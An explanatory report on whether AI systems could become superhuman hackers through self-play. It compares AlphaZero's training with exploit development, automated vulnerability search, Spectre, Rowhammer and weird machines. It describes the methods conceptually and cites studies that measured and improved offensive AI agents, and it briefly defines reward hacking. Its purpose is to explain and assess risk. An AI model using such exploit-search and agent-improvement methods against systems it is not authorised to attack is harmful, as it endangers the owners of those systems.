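# Self-play and superhuman hacking: can AI learn to break software by practising in simulation?

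## What self-play is and what hackers do

Self-play is a way of training an AI system in which the system, or a copy of it, supplies the opponents or the exercises. It has produced programs that beat the best human players of Go and chess, some of which started with only the rules. Hacking, as security professionals use the word, means finding flaws in software and using them to make a computer do something its owner did not permit. Criminals and intelligence services do it, as do specialists whom companies hire to find flaws before attackers do.

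Machines learned Go by practising in simulation millions of times. Whether they could learn to hack the same way depends on what made self-play work in board games and on what hackers do.

### Learning from reward

Self-play belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods. A program, called the agent, takes an action in an environment, which changes in response. After one or more actions, the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher when the result is better. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions that preceded a high reward more likely. In a video game, the environment is the game program, the actions are the player's commands and the reward comes from winning. Microsoft's security researchers applied the same scheme to a simulated office network they built for such experiments. The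 attacker and defender are the agents, the network is the environment, and computer commands are the actions. The attacker usually aims to steal confidential data, and the defender aims to remove the attacker from the network.

### How AlphaZero learned

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Experts had expected play at that level to take at least another ten years (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of games between humans. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random play, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaZero followed within two months and learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in the same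 way, given only the rules of each.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a program with two parts. A neural network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, written p, and one number, v, that forecasts the result. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses those guesses to look ahead. During training it ran 800 simulated continuations before every move, steering towards moves that the network rated highly, that led to promising positions or that it had seldom tried. The share of visits that each move received gives a second, better-considered set of probabilities, π. Learning then goes round in a loop:

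1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are nonsense.
2. The program plays a whole game against itself, searching before each move and choosing according to π for both sides.
3. The rules settle the result, z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. Training adjusts the network so that, for the positions in that game, v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

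The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters and c is a constant. The first term is large when the network forecast the wrong result, and the second when its first guess at a move differed from the search's choice. The third merely keeps the parameters from growing too large.

The second term matters because a game of Go can run to 300 moves, and a win or loss alone reveals little about which of them counted. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026, Jang, a robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo on sabbatical, explained that the search supplies a better move to imitate at every position, even in games the program lost. This is usually true, but searching can make the choice of move worse if the forecasts v are badly off. Language models, the systems behind today's hacking agents, usually learn without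 such help. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, pointed out that simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in an attempt produced the right answer.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo after two hours and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 30 hours. In the final matches, summarised in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the system won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish. The training times are a little misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice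 games, and chess alone took 44 million games.

### What made it work

Board games gave AlphaZero four advantages, and software may lack any of them.

AlphaZero used the exact and complete rules of each game to work out what position each move would lead to, when a game had ended and who had won. Its training environment, the place where a system acts and gets its score, therefore matched the real game, so a chess move that wins in simulation also wins on a wooden board. Most other uses of reinforcement learning face the problem of transfer, which is carrying skill over from training environments to targets the system did not meet in training, but this was hardly a problem for AlphaZero.

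The program could reset freely. After every game it set up the pieces again, and within a game its search could try a line of play, take it back and try another. Few activities allow this. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker, said in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an episode of the podcast Latent Space, that a robot that breaks something cannot undo the action. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) draws a similar contrast between games and language models. A game simulator can put a player in any position, while language models learn mostly from prompts that people have written, and the supply of hard ones is limited.

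The winner was never in doubt. Even Go needed some tidying for this. Human players stop when both agree who holds what. Programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules instead, Jang explained, because a computer can then score any final position mechanically, at the price of sometimes awarding points that a human would deny. An automatic check that decides whether an attempt succeeded is a verifier. Where the verifier and the real aim come apart, a system can earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. (The term has nothing to do with breaking into computers.)

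A beginner who plays only champions learns little. In self-play, both sides improve together, so the opponent is always about as strong as the player, and the exercises get harder as the player gets better. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) says self-play works well because of this automatic curriculum. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trained language models on two-player word games, supports this with an experiment. Models that faced a fixed opponent learned to exploit its habits and stalled, while models that played themselves kept improving. However, players can also adapt too closely to an evenly matched opponent. In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, simulated robots that wrestled and kicked balls developed tactics that worked only against the partner they had trained with. The researchers fixed this by training each robot against several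 opponents, including earlier versions from the same training.

Chess and Go are also two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such games, Brown said, self-play converges on a minimax equilibrium, a strategy that on average loses to nobody. Self-play has no such guarantee in other settings, and somebody has to decide what the system should be getting better at.

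### Four kinds of training under one name

Researchers use the word "self-play" loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field uses the terms self-refining, self-rewarding and self-playing for very different ambitions. The strict definition comes from games. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. Chen and colleagues use a wider definition that suits language models better, counting any training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. Even this wider definition excludes two methods that are often called self-play.

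One of these is reward on a fixed set of tasks, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. People collect, say, a few thousand security puzzles with known answers, the model attempts each one many times, and training reinforces the attempts that a verifier accepts. The tasks do not change as the model improves, so it has nothing left to learn from once it solves them all, and it learns nothing from tasks it never solves.

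Retraining a model on its own successes is closely related to self-play. The model attempts many problems, and the developers then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. STaR, which Chen and colleagues cite as a landmark of training on self-generated data, works roughly like this. SPIN is harder to classify, although it has "self-play" in its name. As *SPADE* (2026) describes it, SPIN trains a language model to tell its own outputs from human demonstrations. The model competes with itself in a sense, but the human demonstrations set the standard, so a model that matched them perfectly could not improve further with this method.

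In proposer-solver self-play, one role sets problems and the other solves them, and often a single model plays both. The hard part is choosing the proposer's reward. A common choice is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, with zero reward for problems the solver never gets right. The proposer then gets the most reward for problems that are hard but possible, so the curriculum gets harder as the solver improves, much as it did for AlphaZero. *Search Self-play* (2025) distinguishes methods that train both roles together from those that generate problems but train only the solver, so that the problem-setting doesn't improve. Brown worries that proposer-solver self-play can produce problems that are difficult but not valuable. For example, a proposer could keep asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model but doesn't lead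 to anything interesting.

In attacker-defender self-play, one role tries to break a system while the other protects it. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defending models, so that each side kept facing stronger opponents. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, did something similar with program code and determined the rewards by running it. This kind of self-play looks the most like a board game, but the resemblance is partial because chess players have the same pieces and the same aim, while an attacker needs only one way in and a defender has to close all of them.

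### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause an unauthorised effect. Hacking involves finding vulnerabilities, building exploits and moving through networks. Defenders have to patch the vulnerabilities that attackers use.

A museum lets visitors upload photographs to its website, and a program on the server makes thumbnails of them. Each photo file contains a caption, preceded by a number that gives its length. The programmer reserved memory for 200 characters and wrote code that copies as many characters as the number specifies, without checking that they fit. A much longer caption therefore overwrites whatever the program keeps next to that space. Programmers call this a memory error, and it is one of the oldest types of vulnerability.

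Somebody first has to find the flaw. An expert might read the code and notice the missing check. The other classic method is fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching what happens. A fuzzer changes ordinary photo files at random, runs the thumbnail program on each one, and keeps the files that make the program crash or reach code that earlier files did not. Eventually it makes the length too large, and the program crashes. A flaw that the program's maintainers don't yet know about is called a zero-day.

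A crash is a long way from a break-in. To build an exploit, the attacker has to arrange the spilled data so that the program carries on and does something useful to the attacker, and modern computers make this hard on purpose. Mitigations are built-in protections that leave the flaw in place but get in the way of anyone using it. One shuffles the program's layout in memory every time it starts, so that an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. Another refuses to run data as if it were code. The museum may also keep the thumbnail program in a sandbox, a confined space with access to few files and no other programs. Against defences like these an attacker often needs a second flaw that reveals the memory layout, and a third to get out of the sandbox, and has to make all three work together. (AI developers use sandboxes too, to keep a model in training away from real systems.)

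An attacker with a private copy of the thumbnail program can practise by offline search, with unlimited attempts and a reset after each failure. But the museum's own server is part of a live network, where an intruder's actions leave lasting traces and staff can end the attempt.

Suppose that the exploit works. The attacker now controls a machine that holds thumbnails and little of value, and starts moving through the network towards the ticket office's payment records. This stage may need no memory error, only a password left in a settings file or a neighbouring machine that nobody has updated. Microsoft's simulated network, CyberBattleSim, models this part of an attack. The attacker begins with one infected machine, sees only part of the network and earns a reward for each further machine it takes over, while a simple defender tries to detect the attacker and wipe infected machines clean.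 On one small example, the best possible attack took about 20 actions, a person needed about 50 on a first attempt, and an agent that acted at random took about 500. Some learning algorithms reached the human level after repeated play. That result is weak evidence about real networks, because the simulation runs no actual exploits and represents each vulnerability as a condition with a probability of success. Microsoft itself stressed that a computer network offers far more actions at a time than the handful in a video game, and that a network's state is huge and hard to read reliably.

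One added line can patch the flaw by comparing the caption's length with the space available, but the maintainers also have to check that legitimate photos still work and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. Every museum that uses the program then has to install the new version. Those that haven't are exposed, because an attacker can study the patch to learn what the flaw was.

Hackers practise many of these skills in capture-the-flag contests, or CTFs. In the puzzle form, players solve a security problem to reveal a secret string, the flag, which proves that they got in. In the team form, each side defends its own computers while attacking everyone else's (Bruce Schneier, *Robot Hacking Games*, IEEE Security & Privacy, 2022). In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a team contest for machines only. Seven finalists, chosen from 100 entries, spent ten hours attacking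 one another and patching themselves, on software written for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then entered the human contest at the same conference and came last overall. None of the systems in DARPA's contest used modern machine learning.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Calling a machine superhuman at hacking may mean that it is cheaper and faster than experts, that it is better than the best expert on a given target, or that it finds flaws that no expert would. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

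The lowest standard for superhuman hacking is doing the same work faster and more cheaply than people. A fuzzer that tries a million files overnight already meets that standard for one narrow job. An AI system could change the economics of security without showing any skill that people lack if it found ordinary flaws in a thousand programs, even if a competent professional would have found each flaw in a week.

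Showing that a machine is better than the best expert on a given target requires a fair contest. A game of Go is already one, since both players face the same board and the rules determine the score. With software, the organisers would have to give the machine and the expert the same program, the same information and comparable time, and repeat the contest on enough programs to rule out luck. Even a machine that clearly wins on average may still have odd weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues showed that an amateur could repeatedly beat Go programs stronger than any professional by exploiting a blind spot.

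The standard example of a machine finding what no expert would is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Silver and Hubert's team at DeepMind credits the move with overturning centuries of thinking about Go. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) reports that within three days AlphaGo Zero invented advanced strategies that human players had never discovered. The equivalent in hacking would be a type of flaw, or a way of combining flaws, that specialists had not thought to look for. A zero-day usually doesn't meet that standard. Nobody had known about the museum's flaw, for example, but any specialist who opened the right file would have recognised it at once.

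## The case that hacking can be practised like a game

Some researchers expect AI systems to learn hacking much as AlphaZero learned chess, because software shares several of the features that made chess easy to practise. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can copy a program and run it, so the training environment can be the real target.
2. Success is easy to check automatically.
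3. A failed attempt costs nothing but computing time.
4. Developers can generate practice tasks without limit.
5. Training can therefore continue past the level of the best human hackers.

Nobody disputes the first premise for software that an attacker can download. An agent that practises on its own copy of the museum's thumbnail program is working on exactly the code that runs on the museum's server, including the missing length check, whereas a robot that learns in simulation later meets friction and dust that the simulator left out. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tests its models this way. The testers put a real program and its source code in a sandbox with no internet connection, and let the model read the code, run it and test its suspicions. Sceptics answer that a program is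 only part of a target. The museum's server also has its own settings, passwords and neighbouring machines, which an outsider cannot copy. An outsider also cannot download software that a company runs only on its own computers.

There is also little dispute that automatic checking works well for memory errors. Anthropic's testers use AddressSanitizer, a tool that watches a program's memory as it runs and reports any illegal access. When they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were real. Sceptics doubt that automatic checking extends to flaws that cause no crash, such as a payroll website showing one employee another's salary.

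Failure has few consequences as long as the attacker practises offline. On a live network, a few wrong passwords can lock an account or alert the staff, so sceptics reject the third premise for live networks.

They accept only half of the fourth. Exercises are plentiful because a crash detector needs no answer key, so any program can serve as one even if nobody knows whether it contains a flaw. Anthropic regularly tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash for each on a five-step scale. Developers can also undo old patches to bring back known flaws, or have a model plant new ones. It is much less certain whether such exercises keep teaching an agent anything useful, and Brown's worry about problems that are difficult but not valuable applies here too.

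### Hacker-AI

Erland Wittkotter made an early version of the argument in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022, when language models could do little hacking by themselves. Wittkotter's *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that finds or creates vulnerabilities, steals cryptographic keys, hides from every detection tool and cannot be removed from a machine it has entered. "Reward is Enough", a 2021 DeepMind paper, inspired the idea. It proposes that pursuing reward in a rich enough environment could produce the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Wittkotter took from it the narrower lesson that one can turn a problem into the rules of a game.

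Wittkotter's proposed game was reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code, without the source code. A human analyst guesses what a variable or function is for, changes it, runs the program and looks at what happens. Wittkotter proposed treating these steps as moves. The AI would estimate how likely each variable or function was to matter for its goal, such as gaining an administrator's rights, then test the likely ones and drop the rest. Each attempt would either succeed or fail, and a simple test would show which. When a commenter doubted that such a system could hide from everyone, Wittkotter replied that reverse engineering is slow and difficult but still "a finite game", for which one can define rules and train an AI. The AI would practise on the attacker's own servers, and the real target would see only the finished attack.

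These posts contain no experiment or training algorithm, and a binary reward gives an algorithm little information. Even AlphaZero's earliest, nonsensical games produced winners, but a program that tried random changes to an operating system would almost never gain an administrator's rights, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Of the four abilities, Wittkotter's comparison also fits finding vulnerabilities better than hiding, because a vulnerability stays in place while an agent searches for it, whereas defenders can change their detection tools after the training ends.

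### What a verifier is worth

A reliable verifier makes even a very low success rate useful. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit for a certain program, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It fails once with probability 0.99, and fails 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

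On average, the 300 attempts contain three working exploits. A verifier can find them automatically, so nobody has to check all 300 by hand, and an agent that fails 99 times out of 100 can still reliably produce an exploit. The security researcher Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), expects this kind of unattended search to make an organisation's ability to hack depend mainly on how many tokens it can pay for.

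Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, worked much like this. According to Carlini and colleagues, a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misreads a piece of code once will probably misread it again. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, explains in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic gets around this. Carlini uses a short script that gives the model the same request each time but names a different source file as the starting point, so each attempt takes a different path through the code.

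An average success rate can also mislead. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts overall may have a 2% chance on half of its targets and no chance on the others. After 300 attempts at each target, it will have broken nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the total. With a 1% chance on every target, it would have broken about 95%.

So far the agent has only repeated its attempts, so it is no better at hacking after 300 of them than it was at the start. Training on the successes could improve it. Suppose the developers run 10,000 attempts on many different programs, and 1% of them, about 100, succeed. The verifier identifies these, and training makes the choices that led to them more likely, such as reading the code that handles uploaded files first, or testing a guess before building on it. If these habits carry over to other programs and raise the success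 rate to 3%, the agent needs only about 100 attempts for the same 95% chance of at least one success. The next 10,000 attempts then provide about 300 successes for training, some of which may be on programs that the agent could not break before.

The verifier has to be very accurate for this to work. If an agent succeeded 100 times and failed 9,900 times, a verifier that wrongly accepted 1% of failures would count 99 of them as successes. The agent also has to succeed occasionally from the start, so much depends on whether the developers can supply exercises that begin easy and get harder.

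Success rates in real tests have risen much faster than in this example. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the model produced 181. But this isn't evidence for self-play, because Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and attributes the gain to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

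The AI researcher Jason Wei generalises the point about checking in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His proposed "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. The ideal task has an objectively right answer and a check that is fast, can run on many solutions at once, is rarely wrong and gives a score that ranks solutions from worse to better. Building an exploit for a memory error does well on every criterion except the last, because the exploit either works or doesn't.

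Partial credit can make up for some of this. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that divides exploit development into 16 abilities, up to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each ability and repeats the hardest checks with the memory arranged differently, so that an agent can't pass by memorising an address. An agent that gets halfway can then earn half the reward.

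Jason Wei's main evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and nearly all of these were easy to check. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to check seldom become popular, so there are few of them for comparison. His law is also limited to tasks that are "possible to solve", and nobody knows in advance whether a well-defended program can be hacked.

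### Improving a hacking agent for $36

Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues make the most careful version of the argument in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They argue that hacking is unusually well suited to self-improvement for two reasons. First, it has a strong verifier. An attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, because scrambled text becomes readable or restricted data comes into view. Second, there is money in it. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, brings criminals more than a billion dollars a year, and many companies pay people who report flaws. The money gives people a reason to fund a lot of practice, but it doesn't affect whether the practice works. Wei and colleagues also distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from "stateful" ones that remember earlier attempts, where they expect much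 less improvement.

Their practical concern was that AI developers test a fixed agent and report how dangerous it is, while a criminal could take the same agent and improve it. To measure by how much, they tried to improve an agent as a criminal might. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely downloadable programming model, inside an existing agent program that let it run commands and see the results. The agent had to improve using only its own attempts and the verifier's responses, without outside help such as hints or a stronger model to learn from.

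The tests were three collections of CTF puzzles. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from a competition for high school students, of which 10 were unsolvable for technical reasons. Wei and colleagues used 54 of the rest for practice and 36 for testing. NYU CTF has 200 harder tasks from New York University's annual contest, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions.

Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent. The table shows how many of the 36 InterCode test tasks remained unsolved on average. The starting figures differ slightly because the team estimated them in two ways.

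| Method | What changes | Test tasks left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The agent starts afresh after each failure | 15.1 after one attempt, 7.0 after ten |
| Longer attempts | The agent can run more rounds of commands | 18.7 with 10 rounds, 16.2 with 20, 15.1 with 30 |
| Prompt refinement | The model reviews its last failure and writes advice for the next attempt | 16.2 after one attempt, 6.7 after ten |
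| Self-training | Training adjusts the model's parameters using its own successes | 16.2 before, 16.8 after five passes through the examples, 16.6 after ten |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the program that directs the agent | 16.2 before, 13.2 after two revisions, 13.4 after nine |

The budget was eight hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and those hours cost less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method, prompt refinement, raised that to over 80%, but after ten attempts it was only slightly ahead of simply trying again.

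The comparison slightly favours the improved agent, because it had many attempts at each task and the unimproved agent had only one. The budget allowed 33 plain attempts per task, or 15 with prompt refinement. The improvement is a real advantage for an attacker with a private copy of the target, but most of it comes from repeated attempts and very little from greater skill.

More and longer attempts also had diminishing returns. A second attempt solved 3.6 more tasks on average, while the tenth solved only 0.3 more. Wei and colleagues note that the share of tasks solved within k attempts often follows a curve of the form exp(−a·k⁻ᵇ), where a and b are positive constants. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, as expected if the easy tasks are solved early and the rest have very low success rates. Extending an attempt beyond 40 rounds did not help. In one 60-round attempt, the agent began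 repeating itself at round five and continued to the end.

The 40% figure applies only to puzzles for high school students. On the harder collections, a single 20-round attempt solved about 3% of the NYU tasks and 6% of the Cybench tasks. More attempts raised these scores too, but the gains levelled off in the same way. These low scores are out of date. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models are rapidly solving Cybench. But an experiment on an older, weaker model can't show how much a current one would gain from the same treatment.

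### What self-training added

Self-training was the only one of the five methods that changed the model itself. Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on each of the 54 practice tasks and trained the model on the 33 successful attempts, much as STaR does. This took 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, which left enough for only about three attempts at each test task.

The result is hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but their count of failures doesn't show this. The original model left 16.2 tasks unsolved, and the trained versions left slightly more. After ten passes, the agent also got stuck repeating itself twice as often as before, and its attempts became more alike, so extra attempts helped less. Self-training alone therefore added little or nothing that would help an attacker. However, a single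 round on 33 examples is a very small test, and the argument relies on many rounds. Wei and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a stronger method that attackers might use, but they did not try it.

None of the five methods is self-play of the kind AlphaZero used. People wrote all the puzzles, which did not get harder as the agent improved. The agent had no opponent and no search to show it a better move at each step. The experiment supports the second and third premises fairly well, since easy verification and low-stakes failures did let a weak agent solve many more tasks. It provides almost no support for the conclusion that training can continue past human skill.

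Some researchers treat hacking as a game without having the agent practise it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an agent that maps possible attack routes from its own notes. A separate program then uses game theory to calculate which routes an attacker should prefer and which a defender should watch, and adds a summary to the agent's instructions. In 44 tests on simulated networks, the share of successful attacks rose from 20% to 43%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. The calculations guide the current attack, much as AlphaZero's search guides its next move, but they do not train the model for later attacks.

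### Beyond human skill

AlphaZero could surpass human players because its training did not depend on how well humans play. Practice at hacking could have the same advantage. A crash detector responds the same way to a flaw every expert would recognise and to one nobody has thought of, so human skill does not limit the reward. This is the best reason to take the fifth step seriously.

It is also the step sceptics deny most firmly, and the four premises do not guarantee it. An agent that learns from its successes has to find a technique by chance before training can reinforce it. A hacking agent that practises on fixed software also has no opponent to expose its weaknesses. The loss of variety in Wei and colleagues' experiment suggests training on successes can make an agent less likely to try something new.

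Ptacek expects AI agents to take over most vulnerability research anyway. He thinks exploits are an ideal problem for them because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails and an agent never gets bored. The best vulnerability researcher he knows agreed that agents will find working zero-days in practically everything, but thought these would be variations on well-documented themes. Experts have never written down many of their techniques, and it is unclear whether agents could work them out for themselves. Ptacek answered that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the highest-impact findings of his own career tended to be boring. If he is right, AI systems could become superhuman at hacking in speed and cost even if practice never takes them beyond what the best experts know.

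## The case that real exploitation is too open-ended to simulate

A board game has published rules, a fixed set of moves and an undisputed winner, and a program can generate all the practice it needs by playing. Sceptics argue that real exploitation lacks all four advantages. Attackers use behaviour that no rule book describes, and they have to discover their own moves. Whether they have broken in can depend on what somebody intended, and people have to build the practice exercises. These objections are separate, and some have much better answers than others.

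### Nobody knows all the rules

Programmers rely on a simplified description of the machine. A processor's manual covers what each instruction does to a program's data, but includes little about how the chip achieves its speed. Two well-known attacks, Spectre and Rowhammer, exploit hardware behaviour that the manual leaves out.

Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, exploits the guesses that fast processors make to save time. Suppose a program must check that a number is within range before using it, and the limit has to come from slow memory. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that waiting for the limit could take several hundred clock cycles, so the processor guesses the outcome of the check and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work. But the discarded work may already have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory. Cached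 data is faster to read, so an attacker can measure read times to infer which data the discarded work accessed, and from that a secret. The museum's thumbnail program was unsafe because it lacked a length check, but Spectre can get past such checks even when the programmer wrote them correctly.

Kocher and colleagues used the Spectre attack to read the whole memory of a test program, and to read a browser's data from JavaScript, the code that ordinary web pages run. Billions of devices had vulnerable chips from Intel, AMD or ARM.

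Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, show exactly what a simulator would miss. Let σ stand for a computer's visible state, meaning everything the manual describes, and μ for its complete state, including the cache. A function R gives the visible state that belongs to each complete state, and many complete states share the same visible one. A program can take in a secret bit and then erase it, so that it ends in the same visible state φ whether the bit was 0 or 1. The complete states μ₀ and μ₁ may still differ, even though

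R(μ₀) = R(μ₁) = φ

If the next step takes longer from μ₀ than from μ₁, an attacker can learn the bit by timing it. The two cases are identical in a training environment that tracks only σ. An agent could practise there forever without discovering Spectre, because the attack doesn't exist there. Mcilroy and colleagues at Google call these weaknesses fundamental design flaws that were "overlooked by top minds for decades".

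Rowhammer exploits the physics of memory chips. Reading the same rows of a chip often enough can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. *EVAX* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, notes that Rowhammer damages data rather than leaking it as Spectre does. A simulated memory chip always returns what the program stored, so it leaves out these bit flips too.

The obvious reply is to practise on real hardware. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, trained a small neural network to build sequences of up to ten instructions, which their software then ran on real Intel processors. In simplified form, the reward was

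reward = (bad speculation + leaked bytes) / number of instructions

Bad speculation measures work the processor started and then discarded. To count leaked bytes, the software planted known data and tried to recover it by timing the cache. Sequences that caused an error earned −10. The longest training runs took 4.5 days on an older processor and 10.5 days on a newer one.

The agent found eight classes of leak-producing behaviour that, as far as Tol and colleagues know, nobody had documented. In one, an instruction that Intel describes as a barrier did not always stop the processor from running ahead. People still had to analyse and simplify what the agent found, and the leaked data was the researchers' own, so these are new mechanisms and not finished attacks. In related work, *uGen* (2026) uses language-model agents to produce demonstrations of hardware attacks, and *ProcReverser* (2026)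 uses them to reverse-engineer processors from the outside.

Using real hardware only partly answers the objection. One of the eight classes appeared on only one of the two processors, so practice on an attacker's own machine may not match the target. But the objection matters less than Spectre's fame suggests. Tol and colleagues had not seen a real-life example of such an exploit, and an agent that knew nothing about hardware effects could still attack the museum through its missing length check.

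### The attacker has to discover the moves

Wittkotter called reverse engineering a finite game, but was less sure about hacking as a whole. In the discussion under the Hacker-AI posts, Wittkotter asked whether hacking is a finite game, in which defenders could hope to remove every vulnerability, or an infinite one. The worry was that complex software has too many possible states for anyone to search.

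Research on "weird machines" gives this worry a precise form. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the expression comes from a 2009 talk, and it refers to an unplanned computer that an attacker finds inside a program and controls through its inputs. The security researcher Thomas Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), supplied a formal definition. It starts from the machine that the programmer had in mind. The museum's thumbnail program, for example, should only ever be waiting for a photo, reading its caption, making a thumbnail or moving between these steps. The real computer can be in vastly more states, which Dullien divides into three sets:

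Q = Q_sane ∪ Q_transitory ∪ Q_weird

A state is sane if it corresponds to something the programmer intended, transitory if it occurs on the way from one sane state to another, and weird otherwise.

An overlong caption puts the thumbnail program into a weird state, but the program may keep running, applying its normal steps to data that no longer means what the programmer assumed. Every further input moves it to another state, so an attacker who chooses the inputs is in effect programming it. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this weird machine that violates one of the system's security properties.

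*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces how hackers arrived at this view. Early exploits carried their own code. When defenders stopped computers from running data as code, hackers began chaining together pieces of code already in the target. For instance, a routine that tracks free memory can become an instruction for changing data elsewhere. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation people thought impossible. Dartmouth even lists a weird machine that computes using only page faults, which occur when a program asks for memory that isn't ready.

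The comparison with chess looks weakest here. A chess player knows every legal move before the first game, but an attacker's instructions depend on the particular program and flaw, and the attacker has to work out what they do while building the exploit. Skill with one weird machine might therefore be of little use on the next.

Small design choices can determine whether a program is exploitable. Dullien wrote two versions of a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password. The versions look identical to a user, but one keeps the secrets in a simple table and the other uses linked lists, in which each entry records where to find the next. An attacker who sends the server n messages should have at most an n/2³² chance of seeing somebody else's secret, which is no better than guessing. Dullien then let an imaginary attacker flip almost any single bit of memory at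 any moment. With the linked lists, one flip was enough to steal a secret. With the table, Dullien proved that the flip gives no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra steps.

The game is technically finite because every real computer has finite memory, but this has little practical value because the number of possible states is so large. The memory of Dullien's toy computer has 65,536 cells of 32 bits each, which gives 2^2,097,152 possible states. That number has more than 630,000 digits, compared with 171 digits for the number of legal positions in Go.

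The better reply is that a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself prevent learning. Bruce Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, recalls being taught in the early 1980s that computers would never master Go because it has too many possible moves. AlphaZero mastered it while examining only a tiny fraction of them. The agent that Tol and colleagues trained had about 10⁴¹ possible ten-instruction sequences to choose from on the older processor, not counting the choice of data for each instruction, and it found leaks within days.

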